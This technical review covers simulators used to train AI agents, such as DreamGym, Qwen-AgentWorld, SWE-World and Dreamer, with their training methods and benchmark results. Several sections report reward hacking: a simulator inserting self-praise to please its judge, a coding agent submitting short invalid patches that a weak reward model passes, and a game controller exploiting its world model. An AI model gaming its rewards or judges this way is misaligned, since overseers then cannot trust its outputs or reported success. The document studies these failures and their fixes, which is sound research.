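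Before each prediction, DreamGym looks up similar cases in a store of past transitions. An encoder turns the current observation and action into a list of numbers, and the system retrieves the stored transitions whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to it, meaning they point in the closest direction. If the agent clicks a "Buy" button, the model might receive examples of what happened after earlier clicks on similar buttons. The store starts with real recordings and grows as DreamGym adds transitions from its own simulations. These additions keep the examples relevant to what the agent is now doing, but later predictions may then be based on simulated transitions instead of real ones.

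The model then writes out its reasoning, followed by the next observation and a reward. The reward is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. To teach the model to reason in this way, Chen and colleagues had a stronger language model explain each recorded transition, saying why this action led to that result. Let $x_t$ stand for everything the experience model receives, including the history and the retrieved examples, and let $R_t^*$ be the explanation. The training loss is

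$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(R_t^* \mid x_t)\; -\;\log P_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid x_t, R_t^*)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to produce the explanation, and the second trains it to produce the right observation given that explanation. One weakness is that the stronger model wrote its explanations knowing what had happened, whereas the experience model has to reason towards an outcome it hasn't seen. The reasoning still seems to help. Agents succeeded on 64% of WebShop tasks after training with the full system, compared with 56% when the simulator didn't reason and 59% when it had no store of past transitions.

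Chen and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need a perfectly realistic environment, as long as its experience is varied, informative and causally sound. They support this with a proof that an agent must improve in the real environment if its improvement in the simulator exceeds two penalties. One penalty depends on how much each update changes the agent. The other depends on the simulator's errors:

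$$2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward, $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest gap between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the simulator needs accurate rewards and consistent transitions, not strict fidelity. But $\varepsilon_P$ is itself a strict measure of fidelity, since it takes the worst case over every situation and action. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, which suits attempts of about ten steps, and $R_{\max}$ is 1, the penalty for wrong transitions is $360\,\varepsilon_P$, while the most any agent could earn is 10. A worst-case error of 3% makes the penalty larger than that maximum. The proof then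 guarantees nothing, so the argument for imperfect simulators has to rest on the experiments.

### New tasks from mixed results

DreamGym also invents new tasks as the agent improves. It starts from tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and it measures this mixture with the variance of the rewards over $n$ attempts:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a task and succeeds in four. The average reward $\bar r$ is 0.5, every attempt differs from it by 0.5, and the variance is 0.25, the highest value possible. If only one attempt succeeds, the average is 0.125 and

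$$V = \frac{0.875^2 + 7 \times 0.125^2}{8} \approx 0.109$$

If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the variance is 0 and GRPO has nothing to learn from.

The experience model writes variations on the tasks whose outcomes vary most between attempts, and a fixed limit on the share of invented tasks keeps the original ones in training. Without these variations, the agent's WebShop score fell from 64% to 57%. Chen and colleagues treat a mix of successes and failures as a sign that a task is difficult but feasible. But the experience model also determines what counts as success in the simulator, so an invented task with mixed results might still be impossible on the real website.

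### Seven environments in one model

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a more ambitious simulator, with versions of 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Each version covers seven domains: web search, Linux terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers, desktop computers, and tools accessed through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. For the domains with a screen, the model reads and writes structured text describing the buttons, menus and other elements, rather than an image.

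The same model can simulate all seven because a system prompt tells it what to be. In the terminal example that the Qwen team give, the five parts of this prompt are as follows:

1. The task description tells the model to predict the exact output of a Linux terminal and to keep track of changes.
2. The action space lists what the agent can do, such as typing a command or pressing Ctrl-C.
3. The initial state describes the computer before the agent starts. It runs Ubuntu 22.04, has Python 3.10 installed and has 41 GB of free disk space.
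4. The demonstrations show sample commands with their output, including the download of a code repository.
5. The simulation instruction sets special conditions. The computer must behave as though only 2 GB of disk space were free, so that a large software package downloads normally and then fails to install.

The initial state and the simulation instruction are optional but important. A detailed initial state leaves the model fewer facts to make up. The simulation instruction lets a developer create a rare failure on demand, here by overriding the free space given two lines earlier. For search, the instruction contains the answer the agent is looking for and an order not to reveal it.

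### Three stages of training

The Qwen team start with continual pre-training, which is further training on a large body of text with the usual next-token objective. The text consists of recorded interactions and specialist material on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and industrial control. The model learns from the recordings how environments respond to actions, and the specialist material supplies facts that the responses may need. For example, a model has to know some medicine to simulate a hospital's records system.

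A model can learn very little from many recorded turns. A note-taking tool may return the note it received, and a model trained on thousands of such turns mostly learns to copy. The Qwen team therefore measure how many of the words in each observation already appeared in the action. If the observation is nearly all repetition, only 5% of its tokens count towards the loss. If the agent opened a file and the observation contains mostly new words, all its tokens count. The repetitive turns remain in the history because later turns may depend on them.

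The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reason before it predicts. A general-purpose reasoning model writes three predictions for each example, each with its reasoning, and a judge picks the best. The team discarded examples where even the best prediction was too poor, which left 7,094 of the 10,250.

The finished model can reason through several steps before it writes an output. In one case, the agent requests data from a local web server and passes the reply to a formatting program. The model reasons that the server never started because Node.js is missing, so the request fails without a message. The formatting program then receives no input and reports a particular error. A model that wrote the output without reasoning first might easily have produced the data the agent expected.

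In the last stage, the simulator itself is trained with reinforcement learning, and each attempt is a single predicted observation. The Qwen team used 92,308 recordings but took only one turn from each. When they took several turns from each recording, the training examples shared most of their history and training quickly collapsed. Processing that history is also the main use of compute, since it can run to tens of thousands of tokens, while the prediction is usually a few hundred or a few thousand.

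Progress in this stage was uneven. The team tracked the smaller model's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, over 440 training steps. The score for format made 90% of its improvement within 90 steps, while the score for consistency with earlier turns took about 250. Factual accuracy rose from 2.03 to 2.26 but remained the lowest score throughout. The model evidently learned the form of the output more easily than its content. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal recordings alone also improved predictions for search, software engineering and MCP tools.

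### How to reward a prediction

A language model judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, where quality means that the output is complete without being wordy. Requiring a word-for-word match with the recording would be too strict, because real output contains times, process numbers and other details that no model could predict. Under the judge's instructions, if the agent prints a file it wrote earlier, the contents must match exactly. If the file was there before the agent arrived and the history doesn't show what it contained, plausible contents are enough.

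The average of the five scores, multiplied by 5, gives a reward between 5 and 25. Some examples also come with a short program that checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The Qwen team mix the two signals nine to one in favour of the judge. If these are weights on a single prediction, an average score of 4 gives a reward of 20.5 when the prediction passes the check and 18 when it fails. Failing the check therefore lowers the reward about as much as losing half a point on the judge's average.

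The team tried two simpler rewards, and neither worked well. In the first, the judge saw the real observation and picked whichever was closer to it, the new prediction or one from the untrained model. Training was slow because the judge's choices became unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Its verdicts became less informative as the predictions got better, and the model barely improved.

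### Praise that raised the score

During training with the five-part rubric, the simulator began reward hacking, meaning that it raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. It inserted favourable comments about its output into the output itself, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

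The comments could do harm if such a simulator were used to train an agent. A real database returns a record or an error, without a comment that everything went well. An agent that keeps reading such assurances could learn to assume that its actions succeeded when they didn't, and would have little reason to check.

The Qwen team made three changes. It used the program-based checks for part of the reward, which the judge could not influence. It gave the judge stricter instructions to look for an exact match wherever the content was predictable, so praise there did not raise the score. It also showed the judge only the model's prediction, without the reasoning, so that any praise in the reasoning could not affect the score.

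These measures are sensible, but they protect some predictions better than others. Programs can check only part of the data, and the assessment of content that only has to be plausible still depends on the judge's preferences. Self-praise is also easy to notice, but it would be much harder to catch a simulator that had learned to make its errors slightly less alarming, or its files slightly tidier, than real ones.

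### Where the real data came from

A simulator can replace the sandbox while the agent trains, but recording the simulator's own training data may have required a sandbox earlier. The three systems differ greatly in this respect.

| System | Training material | Amount | Where the observations came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTM | Invented calls and responses | Over 20,000 tools | A language model, except in the CUDA experiment |
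| DreamGym | Recorded attempts with added explanations | 3,600 attempts for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld, 4,800 for WebArena | The three test environments |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Recorded interactions and specialist texts | Over 10 million recordings | Qwen's own machines and public records |

Chen and colleagues list 80,000 transitions of "real data" for conventional reinforcement learning and zero for DreamGym, but they count only the agent's own interactions and leave out the recordings that trained the experience model. For WebShop, these recordings were 1,600 human demonstrations and 2,000 attempts that the researchers collected with an expert program and with random actions. Chen and colleagues say that an attempt often has about ten steps, so the experience model probably learned from around 36,000 real transitions, nearly half as many as the conventional agent used.

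Chen and colleagues varied the number of recorded transitions from about 2,000 to 20,000 and found that 10,000 were enough for the simulator to train an agent to succeed on more than half of WebShop's tasks. Recordings can also be reused, whereas conventional training needs fresh interaction for every new agent. Developers don't always have to make the recordings themselves. Many of the WebArena recordings came from agents that other groups had submitted to a public leaderboard, although Chen and colleagues again added some of their own.

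Qwen-AgentWorld needed real environments on a much larger scale. The Qwen team ran containers, MCP servers and long-lived terminal sessions, and physical machines hosting Ubuntu, macOS and Android virtual machines. Software continuously generated tasks and agents carried them out, which produced most of the data the team could collect at scale. The team added public material, such as recorded terminal sessions and logs of tool calls, and recordings left over from developing its other models. The last two stages of training used only these in-house recordings.

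Even real recordings needed a lot of cleaning. The Qwen team removed sessions that ran into CAPTCHAs or network errors, because the screen contents no longer followed from the agent's actions. They also removed turns in which the screen hadn't changed, usually because the device was slow. A model trained on those turns would learn to repeat the previous screen whatever the agent did.

An inspector would therefore find the sandboxes at an earlier stage, and possibly at another company. Qwen has published the weights of the smaller model, so a developer can now run a trained simulator without having collected the data. The developer would still need to describe the environment it wants to simulate, and real recordings are useful for that too. To simulate tasks for OpenClaw, an agent platform not used in the simulator's training, the Qwen team took initial states and user requests from a small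 set of real OpenClaw sessions and expanded them into 4,000 simulated environments.

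## Software engineering agents trained without running the code

Software repair is hard to simulate because a program's output can depend on every character of its code, and the agent needs that output to tell whether its repair works. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains coding agents without running the programs they repair.

### Four layers of a coding environment

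Sun and colleagues divide a coding environment into four layers, each of which adds to the one before:

1. The file system holds the repository that the agent reads and changes.
2. The terminal provides general commands for listing, searching and editing files.
3. The sandbox, in their narrower sense of the word, combines the first two. It can handle reading and editing for any repository, but it usually can't run the repository's programs because the libraries they need are missing.
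4. Docker supplies those libraries, so the programs and their tests can run.

The fourth layer takes most of the resources, because every repository needs its own image with the right library versions, and many repositories never build successfully. To avoid this, SWE-World uses a hybrid environment that keeps the first three layers and replaces the fourth with two language models. A transition model predicts what a program would print, and a reward model predicts the test results.

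File operations take very little compute to execute, and a model that simulated them might invent a file and mislead the agent for the rest of the attempt. Executing them also avoids most of the memory problems in the earlier booking example, because the agent's edits persist on disk and both models work from the actual code. However, the transition model returns only text and an exit code (a number that indicates success or failure), so a script that should create a file apparently doesn't.

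### One bug fix from start to finish

Suppose again that a function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The agent searches for the function and opens its file. The sandbox runs both commands and returns the real contents. The agent then writes a short script that calls the function with 1900, and the sandbox saves the script.

When the agent runs the script, SWE-World sends the command to the transition model. The model also receives the script, the bug report, the agent's changes so far, a short analysis of the bug by another language model, and the correct patch. The agent hasn't changed the function yet, so the transition model should predict that the script prints "True".

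The agent now edits the function so that no year divisible by 100 counts as a leap year. The sandbox changes the file, the agent runs the script again, and the transition model predicts "False". The agent submits its patch.

The reward model receives the agent's patch, the correct patch and the tests. Some of these tests failed before the agent's patch and should now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. The model writes a test report and then a reward, which is 1 only if every test passes. One of the tests checks the year 2000, which was a leap year because it is divisible by 400. The agent's patch breaks this case, so the reward should be 0. To assign the correct reward, the model has to predict what the new code does with 2000, or detect that the correct patch includes a special case that the agent's patch lacks.

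SWE-World never shows the correct patch to the agent, but the patch still influences what the agent reads. The transition model is instructed to compare the agent's changes with the correct patch and, if the two are equivalent, to return the output the correct patch would produce. A Python interpreter has no such reference. The comparison probably makes most predictions more accurate, but it could also lead the model to reject a valid repair that looks unusual. Requiring a correct patch also limits training to bugs that somebody has already fixed.

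### Training the simulators in Docker

Sun and colleagues trained 32-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of the transition and reward models on real Docker output. They had two strong language models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, work in containers on tasks from three public collections. Each time an agent ran code, they recorded the command, its context and the real output. At the end of each attempt, they ran the tests and recorded the result. Failed attempts were useful too, because a simulator has to predict failures. This produced 26,000 examples for the transition model and 21,000 for the reward model. The reward model's examples were split equally between passes and failures.

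*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a companion project by many of the same researchers, reports that the three collections contain over 13,500 Docker images. As with Qwen-AgentWorld, real execution therefore came earlier in the process. Another developer could skip this stage because the group has released all four simulators in RUC-AIBOX's *SWE Agent Series*.

As in DreamGym, a larger model that knew the real results added reasoning to each example. Here it was told to reason as though it didn't know them, and a judge removed reasoning that gave a result away. Training on this reasoning hardly improved the transition model, but in an experiment with 4,000 training examples it raised the reward model's accuracy from 0.578 to 0.712. Sun and colleagues explain that an agent can often recover from slightly wrong program output, whereas one misjudged test can reverse the reward.

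Simulation also lets researchers use repositories that nobody has managed to build. Sun and colleagues collected 16,550 new tasks from 3,763 repositories and added them to the fine-tuning pool. For reinforcement learning, they used only the three public collections, which already have Docker images, so those results don't show that an agent can learn this way from software that nobody can run.

### What the benchmark scores show

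Sun and colleagues tested their agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved.

| Stage | 32B agent | 4B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.2 | not reported |
| After fine-tuning on simulated attempts | 52.0 | 25.6 |
| After RL in the simulator | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| Choosing among eight attempts | 68.2 | not reported |

Most of the 32B agent's improvement came from fine-tuning it to imitate 5,700 attempts by stronger agents that the reward model had accepted. To see whether simulation made these attempts less useful, Sun and colleagues trained one model on 5,700 simulated attempts and another on 5,700 attempts from Docker. The first scored 52.2% and the second 51.4%, which is effectively a tie because the difference is four tasks. Adding 3,600 Docker attempts to the simulated ones raised the score to 53.8%.

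This is good evidence that simulated output does little harm to examples for imitation. But a simulator doesn't need to be very good for this purpose, because the stronger agents could already repair software and the trained model learned to reproduce only their thoughts and actions, not the program output.

Reinforcement learning demands more of the simulator, because the agent learns from the simulator's feedback on its own attempts. It raised the 32B agent's score by 3 points, or 15 tasks, to 55.0%, and the 4B agent's score by 4.4 points. Sun and colleagues write that their models "significantly outperform" ones trained with Docker, and they give the example of FrogBoss-32B, which scored 54.6%. Their 32B agent leads it by 0.4 points, or two tasks. The 55.0% comes from the paper's table, but its text gives 54.8%, which would reduce the lead to one task. With 500 tasks, a score near 55%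 has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a lead this small could easily be due to chance. The comparison also omits several stronger agents of the same size that Song and colleagues list, including SWE-Swiss at 58.0% and SWE-Compressor at 57.6%.

The 68.2% is harder to interpret. The agent attempted each task eight times, the reward model judged each attempt three times, and the attempt with the highest average became the answer. According to Sun and colleagues, the reward model's input includes the correct patch and the hidden tests. Nobody has a correct patch for an unsolved bug, so the score shows how well the model grades when it is given the solution, not how well the agent would do on new bugs.

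Docker tests decided whether each final patch was correct, so the reward model couldn't inflate the scores by passing bad patches. It is less clear where the program output the agent saw before submitting a patch came from. Sun and colleagues say that the eight-attempt experiment used "agent rollouts generated by SWT-32B", their smaller transition model, and its single-attempt score is 55.0%, the same as in the main test. If the simulator also supplied the program output in the main test, the agent was getting feedback from a model that had the correct patch. The 55.0% would then be weak evidence that the agent's skill transfers to real software.

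### The cost of simulated output

Sun and colleagues also measured the transition model more directly by keeping the agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fixed and changing only the source of its program output. The agent solved 68.4% of the tasks with Docker, 60.2% (41 fewer tasks) with the 72B transition model, and 55.2% with the 32B version, which they used for reinforcement learning.

Specialised training helped less than one might expect. The score was 59.4% when GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model without this training, acted as the simulator. With MiniMax-M2.1 it was 56.2%, slightly higher than with the trained 32B model.

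Sun and colleagues didn't test the agent with the file system alone and no simulated output, so it is unclear how much the output helped. In a related experiment, *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) put agents using four leading models in a plain Ubuntu container with the repository but without its dependencies or a test runner. The agents could run real commands, but most programs that needed the missing libraries would have failed. Compared with full Docker environments, scores fell by an average of 7.1 points across three benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 lost only 3 to 4 points. These losses aren't directly comparable with the 8 and 13 points above because the agents and benchmarks differ. Still, they suggest that a strong agent can repair a lot of software by reading the code, and that wrong output might be worse for it than no output.

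Models can predict the execution of small programs very well. *CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, presents Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict detailed records of running programs. To make these records, Meta ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded their local variables as each line executed. For the leap-year function, a record would start with the year set to 1900, then give the next line of code and the variables after it ran. The model scored 94.3% on the output part of CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short functions return.

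Repairing a repository is harder to simulate than running a short function. A program's behaviour in a large repository may depend on global variables and external side effects, such as changes to files, which the records for Code World Model leave out. It may also depend on library code that isn't in the prompt. A high score on short functions is therefore consistent with the losses in SWE-World.

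Meta also trained the model on three million recorded attempts at coding tasks, including the environment's responses. It built more than 35,000 executable repository images for its data collection. Code World Model is itself a coding agent, and it scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified by generating several candidate patches and submitting one. That score doesn't measure how well it could train another agent.

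### When the reward model is too weak

The 72B reward model agreed with the real test results 77.0% of the time. About 22% of the patches it marked correct failed the tests, a precision of 0.780. The 32B model, which supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, had almost the same precision, at 0.779.

Precision also depends on how many patches are correct to begin with. Let $p$ be the share of correct patches, $r$ the share of these that the model passes, and $f$ the share of wrong patches that it passes. Then

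$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

For the 32B model, $r$ is 0.770, and the other reported figures imply that $p$ was about 0.55 and $f$ about 0.27. An agent in training may succeed less often. When Song and colleagues trained a similar agent in Docker, its average reward started at 0.35. If $p$ were 0.35 and the model's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 0.61, so about 39 of every 100 passes would be false. An agent can still learn from such rewards because correct patches pass much more often than wrong ones, but it can also learn to produce the kinds of wrong patches that the model tends to pass.

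A second training run used a reward model that didn't reason before giving its verdict. After about 20 training steps, the agent's attempts suddenly became much shorter. It had learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the reward model marked as correct, which is another case of reward hacking.

The training method explains how this can spread. SWE-World's version of GRPO makes four attempts at each task and compares each reward $R_i$ with the average of the other three:

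$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Suppose three attempts investigate the bug carefully but fail, while the fourth gives up early, submits something worthless and passes by mistake. The fourth has an advantage of 1, and each of the others has −0.33. The update makes giving up early more likely, so more of the next attempts are short, and some of those will pass by mistake too.

With the better reward model, the average reward rose steadily and the attempts became only slightly shorter. Sun and colleagues attribute the shortening to greater efficiency. However, when Song and colleagues trained an agent in Docker, its attempts grew longer during training, and the trained agent ran more commands and edited more code. Running a program may be less useful to an agent when a model simulates the output, which could explain the difference, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

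A reward model that is good at choosing the best attempt may still be bad for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that improved an agent's score by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when used to choose among several attempts. Training was stable with the first model but collapsed with the second.

Shum and colleagues trace the difference to two other properties. The first model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one, was 0.095 higher. The model was also about three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores were closer to the real chance of success. Choosing an answer requires only that a correct attempt score highest, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts. SWE-World's success at choosing among eight attempts therefore does not by itself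 show that its rewards are reliable for training.

### Comparing simulated and real reinforcement learning

The most useful experiment would train the same agent twice with reinforcement learning, once in SWE-World and once in Docker. Sun and colleagues don't report this experiment, even in their appendices. The closest comparison is with Song and colleagues, who used the same two base models, the same agent software and nearly identical RL settings, but real containers. Their 32B agent improved from 57.8% to 61.4% and their 4B agent from 27.6% to 33.4%. These gains of 3.6 and 5.8 points are slightly larger than SWE-World's 3.0 and 4.4. But Song and colleagues had first fine-tuned their agents on about 60,000 examples, compared with 5,700 for SWE-World, so the difference may have nothing to do with simulation.

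Zeng and colleagues did start both kinds of training from the same model, although they tested a different hybrid. Their agent works in the plain Ubuntu container, where its commands really run, and only the reward comes from a model, called Dockerless. Dockerless receives the bug report, the agent's patch and the correct patch. It writes two to four questions, such as where the repair should take effect and what else it might break. For each question, a sub-agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns an answer with evidence. Dockerless then scores the patch between 0 and 1.

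Searching the repository helps Dockerless judge repairs that look different from the reference patch. For example, an agent fixed a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib with differently structured code, and its patch passed the real tests. An earlier reward model, the DeepSWE Verifier, scored the patch 0.035. Dockerless confirmed that the change reached both axes of the plot and scored it 0.996. On SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.667 for the DeepSWE Verifier. Dockerless learned to judge patches using 3,700 issues with real test results.

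Zeng and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter agent in three ways. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks.

| Training | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| RL in a plain container, DeepSWE Verifier as reward | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| RL in a plain container, Dockerless as reward | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
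| RL in full Docker environments, executed tests as reward | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Dockerless came close to matching executed tests on all three benchmarks, while the weaker reward model produced no improvement on any of them. This is encouraging for simulated rewards, but reinforcement learning with real tests gained only 1.8 points on Verified and 0.4 on Pro, so a difference between Dockerless and real tests would be hard to detect there. On Multilingual, real tests produced their largest gain, 3.6 points, and Dockerless gained 2.3. The experiment did not test simulated program output, because all of this agent's commands were actually run.

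### Other ways to divide the work

Hybrid environments differ mainly in which resource-intensive steps they simulate. SWE-World simulates both program output and the reward. Dockerless simulates only the reward and does not use the repository's dependencies. According to Sun and colleagues, SWE-RM runs the agent's actions in Docker and combines a model's score with test results.

Some "Docker-free" methods still run the code. *SWE-MiniSandbox* runs all of it, but replaces containers with operating system features that give each task its own view of the file system. Each environment typically needs only about 100 MB of storage. A developer who wants to avoid the overhead of Docker images may find it easier to replace the containers than to simulate execution.

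Developers can also use execution only for the last part of training. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) trains an agent to imitate 300,000 attempts that a larger model made without running code, then 13,000 attempts made with execution. The 32B agent solved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified, more than SWE-World's agent solved with a single attempt. Its developers still needed somewhere to run code, but only for about 4% of the training attempts.

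## Learned world models of screens, games and physical scenes

A language model can simulate a terminal because a terminal returns text. Agents that play video games, control robots or use a mouse often receive images, so their simulators have to predict what the agent would see. Some simulators generate every pixel, while others predict a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and the agent learns directly from those numbers. Li, Jin and colleagues call these pixel-level and latent-level environments, as opposed to word-level ones.

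### Learning inside a dream

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1990, and credits Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) with first making it work at scale on images. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), notes that most earlier work learned a model of the environment but still trained the agent in the real environment.

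The experiment used a scenario from VizDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom, in which the agent has to dodge fireballs. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

An agent acting at random first recorded 10,000 attempts in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a vision network to compress each frame into a latent state $z_t$ of 64 numbers. They then trained a memory network, which keeps a running summary $h_t$ of the past, to predict

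$$P(z_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action and $d_{t+1}$ records whether the agent dies. Since the score is survival time, predicting death also supplies the reward. The last part, the controller, chooses the actions. It has only 1,088 parameters, compared with about 6 million in the two networks, and it learned entirely inside the memory network's predictions. Back in the real game, it survived for about 1,100 steps on average.

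Earlier controllers had learned to cheat by moving in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller had access to the memory network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. They raised the model's temperature setting to make its predictions more random and therefore harder to exploit.

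| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired. The controller got a nearly perfect score in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. Scores in the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed to test in the real game to find the best setting, 1.15. They also needed the real game for the recordings.

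Random play recorded enough of this simple game to train the model, but in a harder game it would never reach most of the situations the model has to predict. For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between training the agent in the model and sending the improved agent back to the real game to record more play.

### The Dreamer method

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn in this way from much more complex environments. The method has four steps:

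1. Encode the observations. A network compresses each video frame into a latent state.
2. Learn the transition. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the earlier states and the agent's actions.
3. Imagine rollouts. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and the two continue in turn without the real environment. The model also predicts the reward at each step.
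4. Improve the policy. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less.

For the last step, Dreamer computes an advantage $A_t = R_t - v_t$. The model's estimate of the future reward from the current state is $v_t$, and $R_t$ is a better-informed estimate that includes the rewards in the imagined rollout. The newest version, Dreamer 4, uses only the sign of the advantage, which gives easy and hard tasks equal influence on training.

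An earlier version of Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a specially designed sequence of tasks, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It learned by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play the game, using 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by paid contractors, with their mouse and keyboard actions. The policy first learned to imitate the contractors and then improved in imagined rollouts. A penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy keeps its behaviour reasonable, and probably also keeps it away from situations that the world model predicts badly.

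Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 one-hour games in new Minecraft worlds. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of them and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven games. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, made the iron pickaxe in 11% of games after imitating the same recordings. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT had imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube videos but rarely got further than making sticks. Before training on imagined rollouts, Dreamer 4's own policy succeeded less often and took longer, which is the most direct evidence that imagination helped.

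Hafner and colleagues divided the work of getting a diamond into 20 tasks and gave the agent a fixed sequence of them during the test, so it didn't have to plan the whole route. It would have struggled to do so because training multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.997 for every frame of delay. A reward 50 seconds (1,000 frames) away counts for only 5% of its value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing.

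Even so, skill clearly carried over from a learned model to real software. The world model also needed surprisingly few recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but only 100 hours of actions, its predictions improved at least 85% as much as with all the actions. Developers might therefore be able to train a simulator mostly on ordinary video, although Hafner and colleagues tested this only in Minecraft.

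### Worlds generated from a prompt

Dreamer 4 simulates one game, while Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a new world that a person or agent can move around in. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model produces 24 frames per second and retains what it has shown for up to a minute. The user can change the weather or add an object by typing a request. However, the agent can do little except move, and the model has trouble simulating several agents at once.

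DeepMind tested its game-playing agent SIMA, which had been trained elsewhere, in these worlds to see whether they would be suitable "for future agent training". *SIMA 2* (2025), by DeepMind's SIMA Team, begins with a similar test of the agent's next version, built on DeepMind's Gemini model. This version had trained only in video games and research environments, but it could find its way to landmarks in photorealistic streets and landscapes.

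The SIMA Team then trained the agent in Genie 3. The agent practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and a Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Training on these attempts raised the agent's scores on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. The agent also improved on most of the test tasks, which took place in natural scenes it had not practised in.

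The SIMA Team fairly calls this a "first preliminary working example". The test scenes were unfamiliar, but Genie 3 generated them too, so the experiment shows that the skill carries over from one kind of generated world to another. It doesn't show that the skill carries over to ordinary software or a physical robot. The tasks mostly involved navigation. The same paper reports a more impressive result in ASKA, a commercial game about building a Viking village, where the agent went from succeeding on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to succeeding on all of them, according to Gemini's scores. But the real game was running throughout, and only the reward was simulated. An obvious next experiment would be to train the agent in Genie and test it in ASKA.

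DeepMind released Genie 4 to a small group of testers in October 2026. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page says Gemini models help keep the simulation coherent. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model divided robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. It also reports DeepMind's view that such worlds could train agents like SIMA, which is a proposed use rather than a result.

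### Differences from text simulators

Images take up far more of a model's memory than text does. Dreamer 4 represents each frame as 256 tokens and its context holds 192 frames, so 9.6 seconds of play takes about 49,000 tokens. A text history of similar length could cover an entire task, so a simulated shop's order confirmation from turn 3 would still be in the history on turn 30. But if a Minecraft player puts iron in a chest and comes back a minute later, Dreamer 4 has no record of what was inside.

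Dreamer 4 is quite consistent within its short memory. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to carry out 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and the person completed 14. Only five could be completed in the best earlier model, partly because it generated large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's most noticeable errors were in the inventory, where items sometimes changed. A text simulator would have an advantage there, since it could list the items.

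| | Dreamer 4 | Genie 3 | Language-model simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 9.6 seconds | About one minute | All the text that fits in the context |
| Reward | Predicted by the world model | Scored by a separate Gemini model | Usually decided by a language model |
| Speed | 21 frames per second on one Nvidia H100 chip | 24 frames per second | One response per action |

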